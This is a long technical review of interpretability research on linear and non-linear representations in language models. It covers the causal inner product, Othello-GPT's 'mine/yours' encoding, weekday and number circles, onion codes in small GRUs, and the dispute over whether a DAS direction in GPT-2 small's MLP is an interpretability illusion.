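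They blame whitening, the change of coordinates that turns the causal inner product into the ordinary one. Whitening equalises the spread of the word vectors in every direction, which tends to push them towards right angles with each other. If there were at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make the vectors exactly orthogonal, and any hierarchy would then pass the test.

Suppose that t, p and c are the whitened vectors for "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", all orthogonal and of length 1. The vector for the nonsense category is their average, v = (t + p + c)/3, and a subcategory containing only "toaster" has the vector t. Then

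v·(t − v) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

so this meaningless hierarchy has the predicted right angle. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its word vectors can't all be orthogonal. But random directions in that many dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, with a typical cosine of about 1/√2048, or 0.02. Polytopes are no more informative, because a few random points in a high-dimensional space nearly always form one.

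In a comment on an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, one of the hierarchy paper's authors agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described two new ones.

The first control replaces each category's parent with a random category. The resulting cosine is far from zero, which was meant to show that high dimensions alone don't explain the right angles. Lee and colleagues respond that this contrast is trivial. If a random parent r is orthogonal to the child u, then (u − r)·r = −r·r, which is always negative. If u and r have equal length, the cosine between u − r and r is −0.71, regardless of what the words mean.

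The second baseline shuffles the word vectors. The right angles remained at first because the subcategory's words were still among the parent's words. Park and colleagues then estimated each vector from a separate random 70% of its words, so the parent's sample no longer contained all of the subcategory's words. The cosines stayed near zero for the real vectors but fell to around −0.2 for the shuffled ones.

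The second baseline is more convincing because real categories pass it and shuffled ones fail. It probably works because words in a real category have something in common, so different samples yield similar vectors. A commenter who drew random sets of words from Gemma's vocabulary found that they also formed polytopes, but with corners closer to the centre than those of the animal categories.

Given this critique, the right angles and polytopes don't count as evidence on their own, but the results on held-out words still do. The same applies to LLaMA-2. Random directions there would have a typical cosine of about 0.016, so the near-zero inner products between concepts are weak evidence. The alignment of held-out pairs is strong evidence, because random word pairs in the same space don't show it.

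### Which changes of coordinates count

The dispute over right angles depends partly on the choice of inner product. In Gemma-2B, the hierarchy's right angles disappear under the ordinary inner product. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which changes of coordinates they permit as mere changes of description. Each claim's permitted changes form a group, so combining two of them or reversing one gives another permitted change.

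| Permitted changes of coordinates | What they preserve | A claim that needs this |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Parallel differences and the dimension of a subspace | Word pairs share a direction |
| Rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and shifts | Angles as well | Two concepts are orthogonal |
| Rotations, reflections and shifts | Lengths as well | A steering vector has a certain strength |

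A claim is stronger if it holds under a larger group of changes. In the king and queen example, the change of coordinates lowers the cosine between the probe and the steering vector from 1 to 0.71 but leaves the model's predictions identical. Comparing a probe with a steering vector by cosine therefore requires choosing an inner product, and researchers often don't state their choice.

Yao and colleagues find such shifts within single studies. Arditi and colleagues, for instance, added a refusal vector to activations at its full length, and also removed the same vector's direction from activations, regardless of its length. Both interventions worked, and the study reported them as evidence for a single refusal direction, but they support different claims.

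The architecture sometimes rules out a claim about angles. Attention compares query and key vectors by their dot product, so multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The multiplication can change the angle between two keys, so that angle is not a property of the function the model computes. This particular transformation doesn't affect the residual stream.

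Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, so the model's angles are a fact about that model. But they argue that a researcher making a more general claim must show that the angles stay the same across training runs.

The choice of coordinates also matters for DAS. When DAS swaps the value along one direction, it keeps everything orthogonal to that direction fixed, and a change of coordinates can change which directions are orthogonal. A rotation could therefore separate two variables in one version of a network but not in another that makes identical predictions.

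### Why linear structure might arise

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) offer two explanations for why models represent concepts linearly, both based on how models learn to predict the next word. They treat a context as settling some concepts and leaving others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word refers to a royal person but leaves the person's gender open.

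The first explanation resembles older theories of word vectors. Suppose a model learns that, whenever the context leaves gender open, the odds of a female word are the same whatever the other concepts are. Then for every such context,

λ·[γ(queen) − γ(king)] = λ·[γ(woman) − γ(man)]

The two word differences can therefore differ only in directions that none of these contexts use. But the assumption is strict, because the odds of one concept usually depend on other concepts.

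The second explanation applies to contexts that determine the gender. The wrong word should then have a probability near zero, so training keeps increasing the odds of the right one. Each word difference acts as a classifier that separates male contexts from female ones, and gradient descent pushes it towards the direction with the widest margin between the two groups. Every word pair separates the same contexts, so all the differences end up pointing the same way.

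Jiang and colleagues prove this for a simplified part of training in which the context embeddings stay fixed. If training also updates those embeddings, from a suitable starting point, the differences between contexts come to align with the differences between words.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences for each concept had average cosine similarities of at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2, the differences between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences aligned best with the matching word directions, but far less closely than in the simulations. Both explanations concern the product of context and word vectors, so they apply directly only to the last layer.

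The statistics of the training text may also explain hierarchies. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) shows that how often words appear near each other is enough to produce a hierarchical arrangement in simple word vectors. This arrangement separates broad categories first, then narrower ones. Language models have a similar arrangement, which doesn't require concepts to be exactly orthogonal.

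Co-occurrence may also determine which relations a model represents linearly. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues, who found linear representations in GPT-J and OLMo-7B for relations whose words often appear together, such as country and capital. They found none for rarer combinations, such as company and CEO.

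## Features that are not single directions: game boards, weekdays and sequence memory

The concept directions in LLaMA-2 support the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis. The strong form covers every feature, so a single counterexample would refute it.

Many versions of the hypothesis claim both that a feature occupies a linear subspace and that this subspace is a single direction. A feature that occupies a plane contradicts only the second claim, and DAS can still isolate it by swapping two coordinates instead of one. A non-linear feature contradicts both claims, because no linear subspace holds it separately from the other features.

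### The Othello board

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from a list of earlier ones. Its input did not include the board, but nearly all its predictions were legal.

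"Emergent World Representations" trained probes on the activations of an Othello-playing model to test whether it kept track of the board. The probes classified each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes did badly, while probes with a hidden layer did well. The paper also used gradient descent to adjust the activations until the non-linear probes classified a disc differently, and the model's predictions changed to suit the new position. The model therefore seemed to represent the board non-linearly and use that representation to make its predictions.

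In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) changed only the probes' labels, from black and white to "mine" (the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent). Lee and colleagues report that linear probes were 62–75% accurate at telling black from white, and 99% accurate at telling mine from yours. Nanda and colleagues could also edit the model's representation of the board just by adding a vector along the new probe's direction.

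A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then

colour = m × t

where +1 means black. If the network stores m and t along two directions, black discs lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates these two pairs of opposite corners, so a linear probe can't read the colour. A probe with a hidden layer can multiply m by t.

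The wrong label would also make the result of an interchange intervention misleading. Suppose a square holds a white disc in the base run, with black to move, and a black disc in the source run, with white to move. If the algorithm has a variable for colour, swapping it should turn the disc black. But the disc is "yours" in both runs, so swapping m changes nothing. Swapping t as well would turn this disc black, but it would also reverse the colour of every other disc. DAS would therefore give colour a low score even though the network represents the whole board linearly.

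A failed linear search may therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong variable. "Mine" and "yours" are natural labels for this network because Othello's rules are the same for both players. But a defender of the strong hypothesis could answer any counterexample by claiming that a better label exists, so a new label needs its own evidence. Nanda and colleagues provided it by showing that edits along the new directions changed the network's predicted moves.

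### Weekdays on a circle

The days of the week repeat, so a line from Monday to Sunday would put these two neighbouring days at opposite ends. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days in calendar order around a circle, and the months around another.

A circle needs two coordinates, but so do many pairs of unrelated features. Engels and colleagues therefore define when a feature is truly multidimensional. It is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

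- The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude are their example.
- The parts are never active at the same time, as with a separate direction for each breed of dog.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in this way. If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), a first coordinate of −0.22 means Wednesday or Saturday, so the second coordinate must be 0.97 or −0.97. The coordinates are therefore dependent, and rotating the circle doesn't change that. Both are also usually active.

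Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use graded versions. One measures how much information the two parts share after a rotation chosen to make that amount as small as possible, and the other measures how many points fit in a narrow strip. When they applied both to 1,000 clusters of similar sparse autoencoder directions in GPT-2, the clusters for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. These scores describe the shape of the data and can't show whether a model uses the circle.

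Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 125 of 144 month questions. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, although it also has circular representations of weekdays and months.

The patching test on Mistral and Llama had three steps:

1. Take the five directions in which the activations at the day or month vary most, and fit a linear probe that maps them to points on a circle.
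2. Set the circle's two coordinates to the point for a different day or month.
3. Replace the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts, so that no other copy of the original day remains there.

In early layers, this intervention changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's score (logit) averaged 2.58 above the original answer's. Intervening on the plane that the sparse autoencoder had found without labels gave a difference of 2.01. When Engels and colleagues tried points inside and outside the circle, the model's answer depended mainly on the angle.

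This is strong evidence that the plane encodes the day of the week. The result contradicts the claim that every feature is a single direction, but a plane is still a linear subspace, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge. The test doesn't show that the model calculates by moving around the circle, because replacing one point with another would work equally well if later layers only recognised seven points.

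### Addition on several circles

Numbers don't repeat, but their digits do. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that language models represent a number as a point on a helix. One coordinate grows with the number n, while others go round circles:

n, cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T), for periods T such as 2, 5, 10 and 100

The circle of period 10 gives the last digit, and the circle of period 2 gives whether the number is odd or even. To add a and b, a model can add their angles, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The helix is curved but lies in a linear subspace, so swapping the activations in that subspace swaps the number.

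Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by computing an ordinary sum first, rather than by adding on a circle of period 12. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only later converts 14 to February.

The two accounts make different predictions for questions that share an answer:

| Question | Sum | Answer | Angle, period 5 | Angle, period 10 | Angle, period 12 |
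|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month after January | 2 | February | 144° | 72° | 60° |
| Six months after August | 14 | February | 288° | 144° | 60° |

On a month circle, questions whose sums differ by 12 lead to the same point. To test whether the model distinguishes them, Feucht and colleagues used DAS to find the subspace for the answer, then swapped states between month questions and plain addition. Moving the state from "six months after August" into an addition prompt should produce 14, and such swaps gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases. This figure includes "echo" cases, in which the model answered 114 instead of 14. Different sums that lead to the same month, such as 9 and 21 for September, produced different numbers.

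Swaps in the other direction also worked. Moving the state from "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer "February" about as often as it normally gets month questions right.

The timing is also evidence against the month circle. DAS could swap the starting month with nearly 100% accuracy just before the MLP of layer 18, and the answer with 100% accuracy after that layer. But a circle for the answer did not reliably appear at that token until layers 22 to 25.

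Within that MLP, 28 neurons performed most of the computation, in groups that matched periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86%. Steering the circles directly also changed the answers, but only after Feucht and colleagues made the circles ten times larger, which suggests that these features don't fully control the result.

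Engels and colleagues called the circles the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. The circles carry the starting day or month, but at least in Llama-3.1-8B, the arithmetic happens elsewhere. Both studies used successful interventions but reached different conclusions because Feucht and colleagues tested the calculation as well as its input.

### Seven points or a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues also saw signs that the weekday circle represents time continuously. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt that a continuous representation of time explains them. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far, while neighbouring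 days are 44° to 60° apart.

They then intervened on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation up to halfway towards the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. They also took a direction outside the ring from the difference between late and early times. A change of the same size along that direction moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore represents the time of day, but not as a position between two days.

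Moving around the ring in an early layer also changed the output in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days. This is weaker evidence for seven separate states, because the scores of the weekday words themselves account for much of the pattern.

Gupta and colleagues varied how strongly prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" favoured one day. When both days were equally likely, the activations stayed near one day's angle rather than lying halfway between the two, but they were 21–27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain.

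If the angle encodes the day and the distance from the centre encodes the confidence, the two variables are non-linear in the stricter sense, because no rotation can separate a distance from an angle. But Gupta and colleagues only observed this pattern. To test it, a researcher would have to change the distance while keeping the angle fixed, and check that the model's confidence changed but the day did not.

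### Sequences stored by magnitude

Much smaller networks provide a clearer case of non-linear coding. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to repeat a sequence of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*). A GRU reads one token at a time and keeps a single state vector, so that vector must hold the whole sequence before the network starts repeating it.

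A separate direction for every symbol in every position would require 30 × 9 = 270 directions, but the smallest networks had states of only 48 or 64 numbers. They seem to have used the same 30 directions for every position and marked position by size, adding each later symbol at a smaller scale. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network reads the sequence by peeling off one layer at a time.

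Their toy version multiplies the scale by 0.4 at each step. With just two symbols, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), the sequence A, B, A becomes

1 × A + 0.4 × B + 0.16 × A = (1.16, 0.40)

To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the symbol with the largest number, subtracts it at the current scale, and continues.

| State | Output | Subtract |
|---|---|---|
| (1.16, 0.40) | A | 1 × A |
| (0.16, 0.40) | B | 0.4 × B |
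| (0.16, 0) | A | 0.16 × A |

Changing the middle token to A requires adding 0.4 × (A − B) = (0.40, −0.40). The result is (1.56, 0), which the network decodes as A, A, A.

A linear swap can't make this change. Suppose the source is B, A, B, whose state is (0.40, 1.16). Swapping the first coordinate into the base gives (0.40, 0.40), and swapping the second gives (1.16, 1.16). Swapping both reproduces the source, and rotating the axes first doesn't help. Swapping a subspace always moves the base towards the source or leaves it where it is, but the correct change moves it directly away. The source has an A in the middle, but its state contains less A overall than the base's.

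### Linear and magnitude-based edits compared

Csordás and colleagues first expected a linear code, so they used a version of DAS to look for a separate subspace for each position, and then for each pair of neighbouring tokens. After both searches failed on the smallest networks, they examined the gates that control how much of each new token enters the state. In a large network, the gates closed sharply, a few at a time, but in a small one they all closed gradually together, which would make each token's contribution smaller than the last.

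This suggested a different intervention. To replace one token with another at position j, they added a scaled difference:

new state = old state + s(j) × [E(new token) − E(old token)]

Training determined a vector E for each symbol and the rule for the scale s(j), but did not change the network's own weights. The table shows how often each method produced exactly the intended sequence.

| Size of the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
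|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear swap, one token per subspace | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear swap, a pair of tokens per subspace | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Magnitude-based edit | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The magnitude-based edit also works on the largest networks, which have linear codes, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network uses an onion representation. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit can imitate the sharp gates of a large network by using a different scale for each coordinate.

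Several controls make the conclusion for small networks more convincing. Accuracy at size 64 fell from 87% to 21% when the scale no longer shrank exponentially with position. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks that did not receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence. Without that feedback, a network can't determine which layer to remove next. At size 64, these networks learned a linear code instead. Swaps of token pairs succeeded 95% of the time, while the magnitude-based edit succeeded only 41% of the time. DAS can therefore find a linear code in a network of this size when there is one.

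Probes gave a similar result. On the original networks of size 64, a linear probe that read the whole sequence at once was right 1% of the time, and a non-linear one 4%. A probe that subtracted each token before reading the next was right 97% of the time. This suggests that a probe needed the right procedure as well as non-linearity.

Together, these results refute the strong hypothesis for small GRUs, but they don't show that the code is common. It suits a sequence that the network reads back in order, but it gives no direct access to, say, the fifth token. It is less useful in a transformer, where attention can look up earlier tokens separately. *Attention Mean Fields* reports a limited check of this kind in a transformer's attention heads.

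That study, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), found that the size of the heads' output was only weakly related to a token's position. The heads instead represented position as a smooth curve in two dimensions.

### Whether pretrained language models have non-linear variables

Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (August 2025) that nobody knew of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. They cited the weekday circles as multidimensional but linear. They also noted that most studies assume linearity from the start, so the lack of examples partly reflects how researchers have searched.

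Non-linear methods seem to do better in some later results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to locate variables in pretrained models. In Llama-3.1, adding non-linear functions to DAS raised the average IIA for a city's country from 58% to 70%, and for its continent from 75% to 83–84%. For the carry in addition, the one non-linear variant tested scored 53%, against 54% for ordinary DAS.

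These gains don't establish that the variables are non-linear. The more flexible variant used its extra MLP only during training, so the MLP may just have helped the search find a better subspace. This variant also did no better overall than a simpler one without the MLP. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible map can find variables that the model doesn't use, and they call for more controls.

*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) poses the most direct challenge to the linear representation hypothesis, reporting a non-linear feature that governs refusal in two pretrained models. But a linear map can fail for reasons other than the feature being non-linear, as the Othello case shows, and a flexible map can succeed by doing some of the computation itself. The onion result is more convincing because it identifies a simple, specific code, and because a linear search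 succeeded in similar networks.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) goes further, calling the strong hypothesis "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. But the version it rejects requires features to be universal, scalable and disentangled as well as linear. A feature could fail any of the other requirements and still occupy a linear subspace.

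Work from 2026 challenges the 2025 statement but has not clearly overturned it. Single directions are too restrictive to represent weekdays and numbers, but linear subspaces still account for the best-tested variables in pretrained language models.

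## A direction in GPT-2 that changes the answer through an unused pathway

A linear search can miss a variable that a network stores in a non-linear form. It may also find a variable in a part of the network that doesn't use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reported such a case in the language model GPT-2 small and called it an interpretability illusion. Several of the researchers who developed DAS replied that it was not an illusion. The dispute is unusually concrete because researchers had already worked out much of how GPT-2 small performs the task studied.

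### Indirect object identification

In this task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". The subject, John, appears twice, and the answer is the other name, Mary. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The average logit difference, the logarithm of the odds of the right name against the wrong one, was 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as likely as "John".

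GPT-2 small has 12 layers, numbered from 0, with 12 attention heads in each. Wang and colleagues traced the task to a circuit of 26 heads. Its main route has three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it was.
2. At the last token, four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 copy this record into the residual stream. (S stands for subject.)
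3. Name mover heads in layers 9 and 10 read the record, attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

The S-inhibition heads send two signals, a token signal that identifies the name to avoid and a position signal that identifies the place to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Reversing only the position signal moved the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so that the model favoured "John" on average, while reversing only the token signal lowered it to 1.77. The position signal is a good target for DAS because it has two values, a strong effect, and known heads that write and read it.

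The circuit is an incomplete account. It kept 87% of the logit difference when Wang and colleagues replaced the other heads' outputs with averages. But by searching, they also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. Removing all the name movers from the model cut the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over.

The account is weakest for the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues did not intervene on in their main experiments. In early tests, the model still did the task well after losing any one MLP other than the first, but it failed after losing all the later ones together. The dispute concerns one of those later MLPs.

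### How a swap can activate a dormant pathway

Suppose a component has two activations. The first varies between inputs but has no effect on later layers, so it is causally disconnected. The second would affect the output, but it is zero for every natural input, so it is dormant. The component's state is (1, 0) on the source input and (0, 0) on the base input. The component adds twice its second activation to the output, so it adds zero for both inputs.

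Now patch along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The source has a projection of 1/√2 on v, and the base has a projection of 0, so

new state = (0, 0) + (1/√2 − 0) × (1, 1)/√2 = (1/2, 1/2)

The dormant activation is now 1/2, which no natural input produces, and the component adds 1 to the output. Swapping the first activation alone gives (1, 0), swapping the second alone gives (0, 0), and swapping both gives (1, 0). None of these swaps changes the output. The diagonal direction does change it, because it converts a difference in the disconnected activation into a change in the dormant one. Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mixture of the two produces the largest change.

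The example adds a pathway that the network uses. Three neurons hold x, 0 and x, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the network outputs x through the third neuron. The table shows swaps from a source with x = 5 into a base with x = 1.

| What the swap replaces | Neurons afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
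| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second neurons | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Judged by the output alone, the diagonal direction is as good as the third neuron.

Makelov and colleagues expect most MLPs that lie between two communicating parts of a transformer to have the same two kinds of direction, disconnected and dormant. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden activations, which an output matrix turns into 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations therefore have no effect on the output. A signal in the residual stream also enters the MLPs along the way, so their hidden activations tend to carry it, including in the ignored dimensions. The output matrix can write in any direction of the residual stream, including the one that later heads read. An MLP can therefore have both kinds of direction even if it does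 nothing for the task.

### Two directions for the same signal

Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction on the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP and another on the residual stream just after layer 8, both at the last token. Both locations lie between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. They swapped the activations' components along each direction between sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same sentence with the first two names reversed. The right answer is "Mary" both times, but swapping in the other sentence's position signal should make the model answer "John". The test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording.

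The main measure is the fractional reduction in the logit difference, 1 − (difference after)/(difference before). At 100%, the two names are equally likely. The last column shows how often the model gave the wrong name.

| What the swap replaces | Cut in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden activations of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
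| Only the part of it that the output matrix uses | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name movers can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole MLP layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but swapping one direction within it removed nearly half of that name's advantage. Removing the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores eliminated most of this effect. The MLP normally wrote similar amounts for both name orders along the direction that guides the name movers, but swapping the single direction made those amounts differ strongly.

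The problem also occurs in subspaces with many dimensions. Swapping a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP cut the logit difference by 62%. Makelov and colleagues then enlarged the subspace to contain the ignored and used parts of every direction separately. The effect fell to 17%, because a change in the ignored part no longer forced a change in the used part.

Their most telling control used an MLP with random weights. They trained a DAS direction on its hidden activations and added the resulting change in its output to the real MLP's output. This direction cut the logit difference even more than the original one. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so DAS must have succeeded because the MLP is between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it. Success in the real MLP is therefore poor evidence that the MLP takes part in the task.

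Makelov and colleagues accept the residual-stream direction as faithful, because it passed checks that the MLP direction failed:

- **Readers.** Removing the part that the name movers can't read hardly reduced its effect. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most changes which name these heads attend to, which they computed from gradients without DAS. Random directions would have a similarity of about 0.03.
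- **Writers.** Of all the heads and MLPs, only the S-inhibition heads wrote different amounts along it for the two name orders.
- **No way around.** All earlier updates to the last token's state pass through this location, so no earlier component can send the signal past the patch. The MLP direction has no such guarantee, since the real signal bypasses the MLP.

These checks link the direction to known parts of the circuit, which is much stronger evidence than a changed answer. But they depend on the earlier circuit analysis. Every part of the residual stream can be read by at least one later head, so Makelov and colleagues had to define the readable part by the name movers alone. They couldn't have done this for a task whose circuit nobody had studied. The size of the effect adds little evidence, even though it exceeds that of the whole residual stream. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and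 Ayvaz, 2026) shows that a learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole state without isolating the concept any better, as the next section explains.

### Editing a fact where the model may not store it

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in factual recall, using the larger GPT-2 XL and 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, they trained a DAS direction in an MLP to make the model answer one prompt with the other fact's answer, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Swapping along these directions often worked, but swapping the whole MLP activation, or only the part of the direction that the output matrix uses, had almost no effect.

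Such a patch is closely related to rank-one editing, a way of changing a fact in a model permanently. The best-known method, ROME, replaces an MLP's output matrix W with W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. For a hidden activation h, this adds (b·h)a to the MLP's output. A patch along v, from a source activation s into a base activation h, adds

[v·(s − h)] Wv

The edit therefore has the same effect as the patch at that token if a equals this whole expression and b·h = 1. Unlike the patch, the edit also applies to every other token, but Makelov and colleagues found that this made almost no difference to the results.

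They also did the reverse, starting from ROME edits and looking for a single direction that would imitate each one. They found close matches in layers 20 to 35, but only by allowing directions of any length. These directions also depended on the part that the output matrix ignores. Without that part, the directions achieved less than a thousandth of the possible increase in the new answer's probability.

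This could explain why rank-one editing can work even in layers where the model does not seem to store the fact, as Hase and colleagues reported in 2023. It is acceptable for an edit to use a dormant pathway, since its purpose is to change the model, but a successful edit does not show that the layer had stored the fact.

### Whether good explanations fail the same test

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that such directions are common in MLPs, and call this a "simple fact about the geometry of representations". Nothing keeps the activations that inputs produce out of the dimensions that later weights map to zero, so even a correct direction will usually have a component in those dimensions. A test that penalises directions for depending on that component could reject good explanations.

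Their example is the third neuron of the three-neuron network, which everyone agrees is a good explanation. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a used part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching the neuron raises the output from 1 to 5, while patching with the used part raises it to 1.8. The used part keeps only 20% of the effect, so the good explanation looks like an illusion.

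This calculation is flawed because it skips a step in the original test, which rescales the used part from length 0.45 to length 1. The effect of a patch grows with the square of the length, so after rescaling the output is 5 and the third neuron passes. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would increase the loss, but it removes the loss entirely.

Their broader point still holds because the diagonal direction also passes the test. After rescaling, its used part also raises the output to 5. Without rescaling, the used part keeps 40% of the direction's effect, twice as much as for the good direction. The test can't distinguish the two directions in this network because the output is a single number, so the weights use only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and the used part of any other direction must lie along it.

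GPT-2's MLP output matrix uses 768 dimensions, and the real position signal bypasses the layer, so the part of a direction that the matrix uses can have a weak effect. The drop from 46.7% to 13.5% is therefore informative in GPT-2, although the same test is uninformative in the example meant to explain the result.

### Which parts of a network are real

Wu and colleagues also question whether the diagonal direction is less real than the third neuron. Rotating the three-neuron network's axes can make the diagonal direction one of them. The input then travels along that axis to the output, and the other two axes are disconnected and dormant. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network has several correct descriptions, much as x − x + x contains more than one copy of x.

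Checking for unnatural states also doesn't distinguish the two swaps. Swapping the diagonal direction produces (3, 2, 1) and swapping the third neuron produces (1, 0, 5), and no input produces either state.

For GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues answer that the corresponding rotation would mix MLP activations with the outputs of attention heads. They regard heads and MLPs as meaningful units because earlier research found that they do different kinds of work. No swap of activations can prove this assumption about how to divide up a network.

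Makelov and colleagues also concede that the MLP could contain two position features that cancel out. In the two-activation example, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 both vary with the input, and changing either alone would affect the output, but their effects cancel exactly on natural inputs. Makelov and colleagues find this unlikely as a general explanation, because it would require such a cancellation in nearly every MLP between two communicating components. The random MLP result supports their view, since training can't have put cancelling features there. Wu and colleagues do not discuss that control.

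### Whether DAS found anything in the first place

Wu and colleagues read the MLP result as a failure to find any relevant structure, not as a success that needed explaining away. The swap switched only 4.2% of answers, whereas GPT-2 small gets about 92% of these sentences right, and DAS had scored around 85% on Alpaca's price task. Their own run gave similar results, with an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so a researcher who looked only at IIA would have correctly chosen the residual stream.

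They also object to measuring a patch's effect by the percentage cut in the logit difference. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the cut is about 50%, but the model's behaviour has hardly changed. This is a fair concern about the measure, but it doesn't apply to these GPT-2 experiments, where the average logit difference was about 3.3. A cut of 46.7% from that level lowers the odds of the right name from roughly 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1.

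A component can also matter even when its IIA is low. Makelov and colleagues point out that because four heads write the position signal, changing one component will rarely switch the answer. The reply by Wu and colleagues contains good evidence for this. They ran DAS on single heads in layer 8 and got an IIA of 0% for every one, including heads 6 and 10, which are two of the four S-inhibition heads. But when they ran DAS on all the heads together, leaving out one at a time, the IIA dropped most without head 6 or head 10. An IIA of 4% therefore can't show that the MLP is irrelevant. The −8% from swapping the whole layer is better evidence of that.

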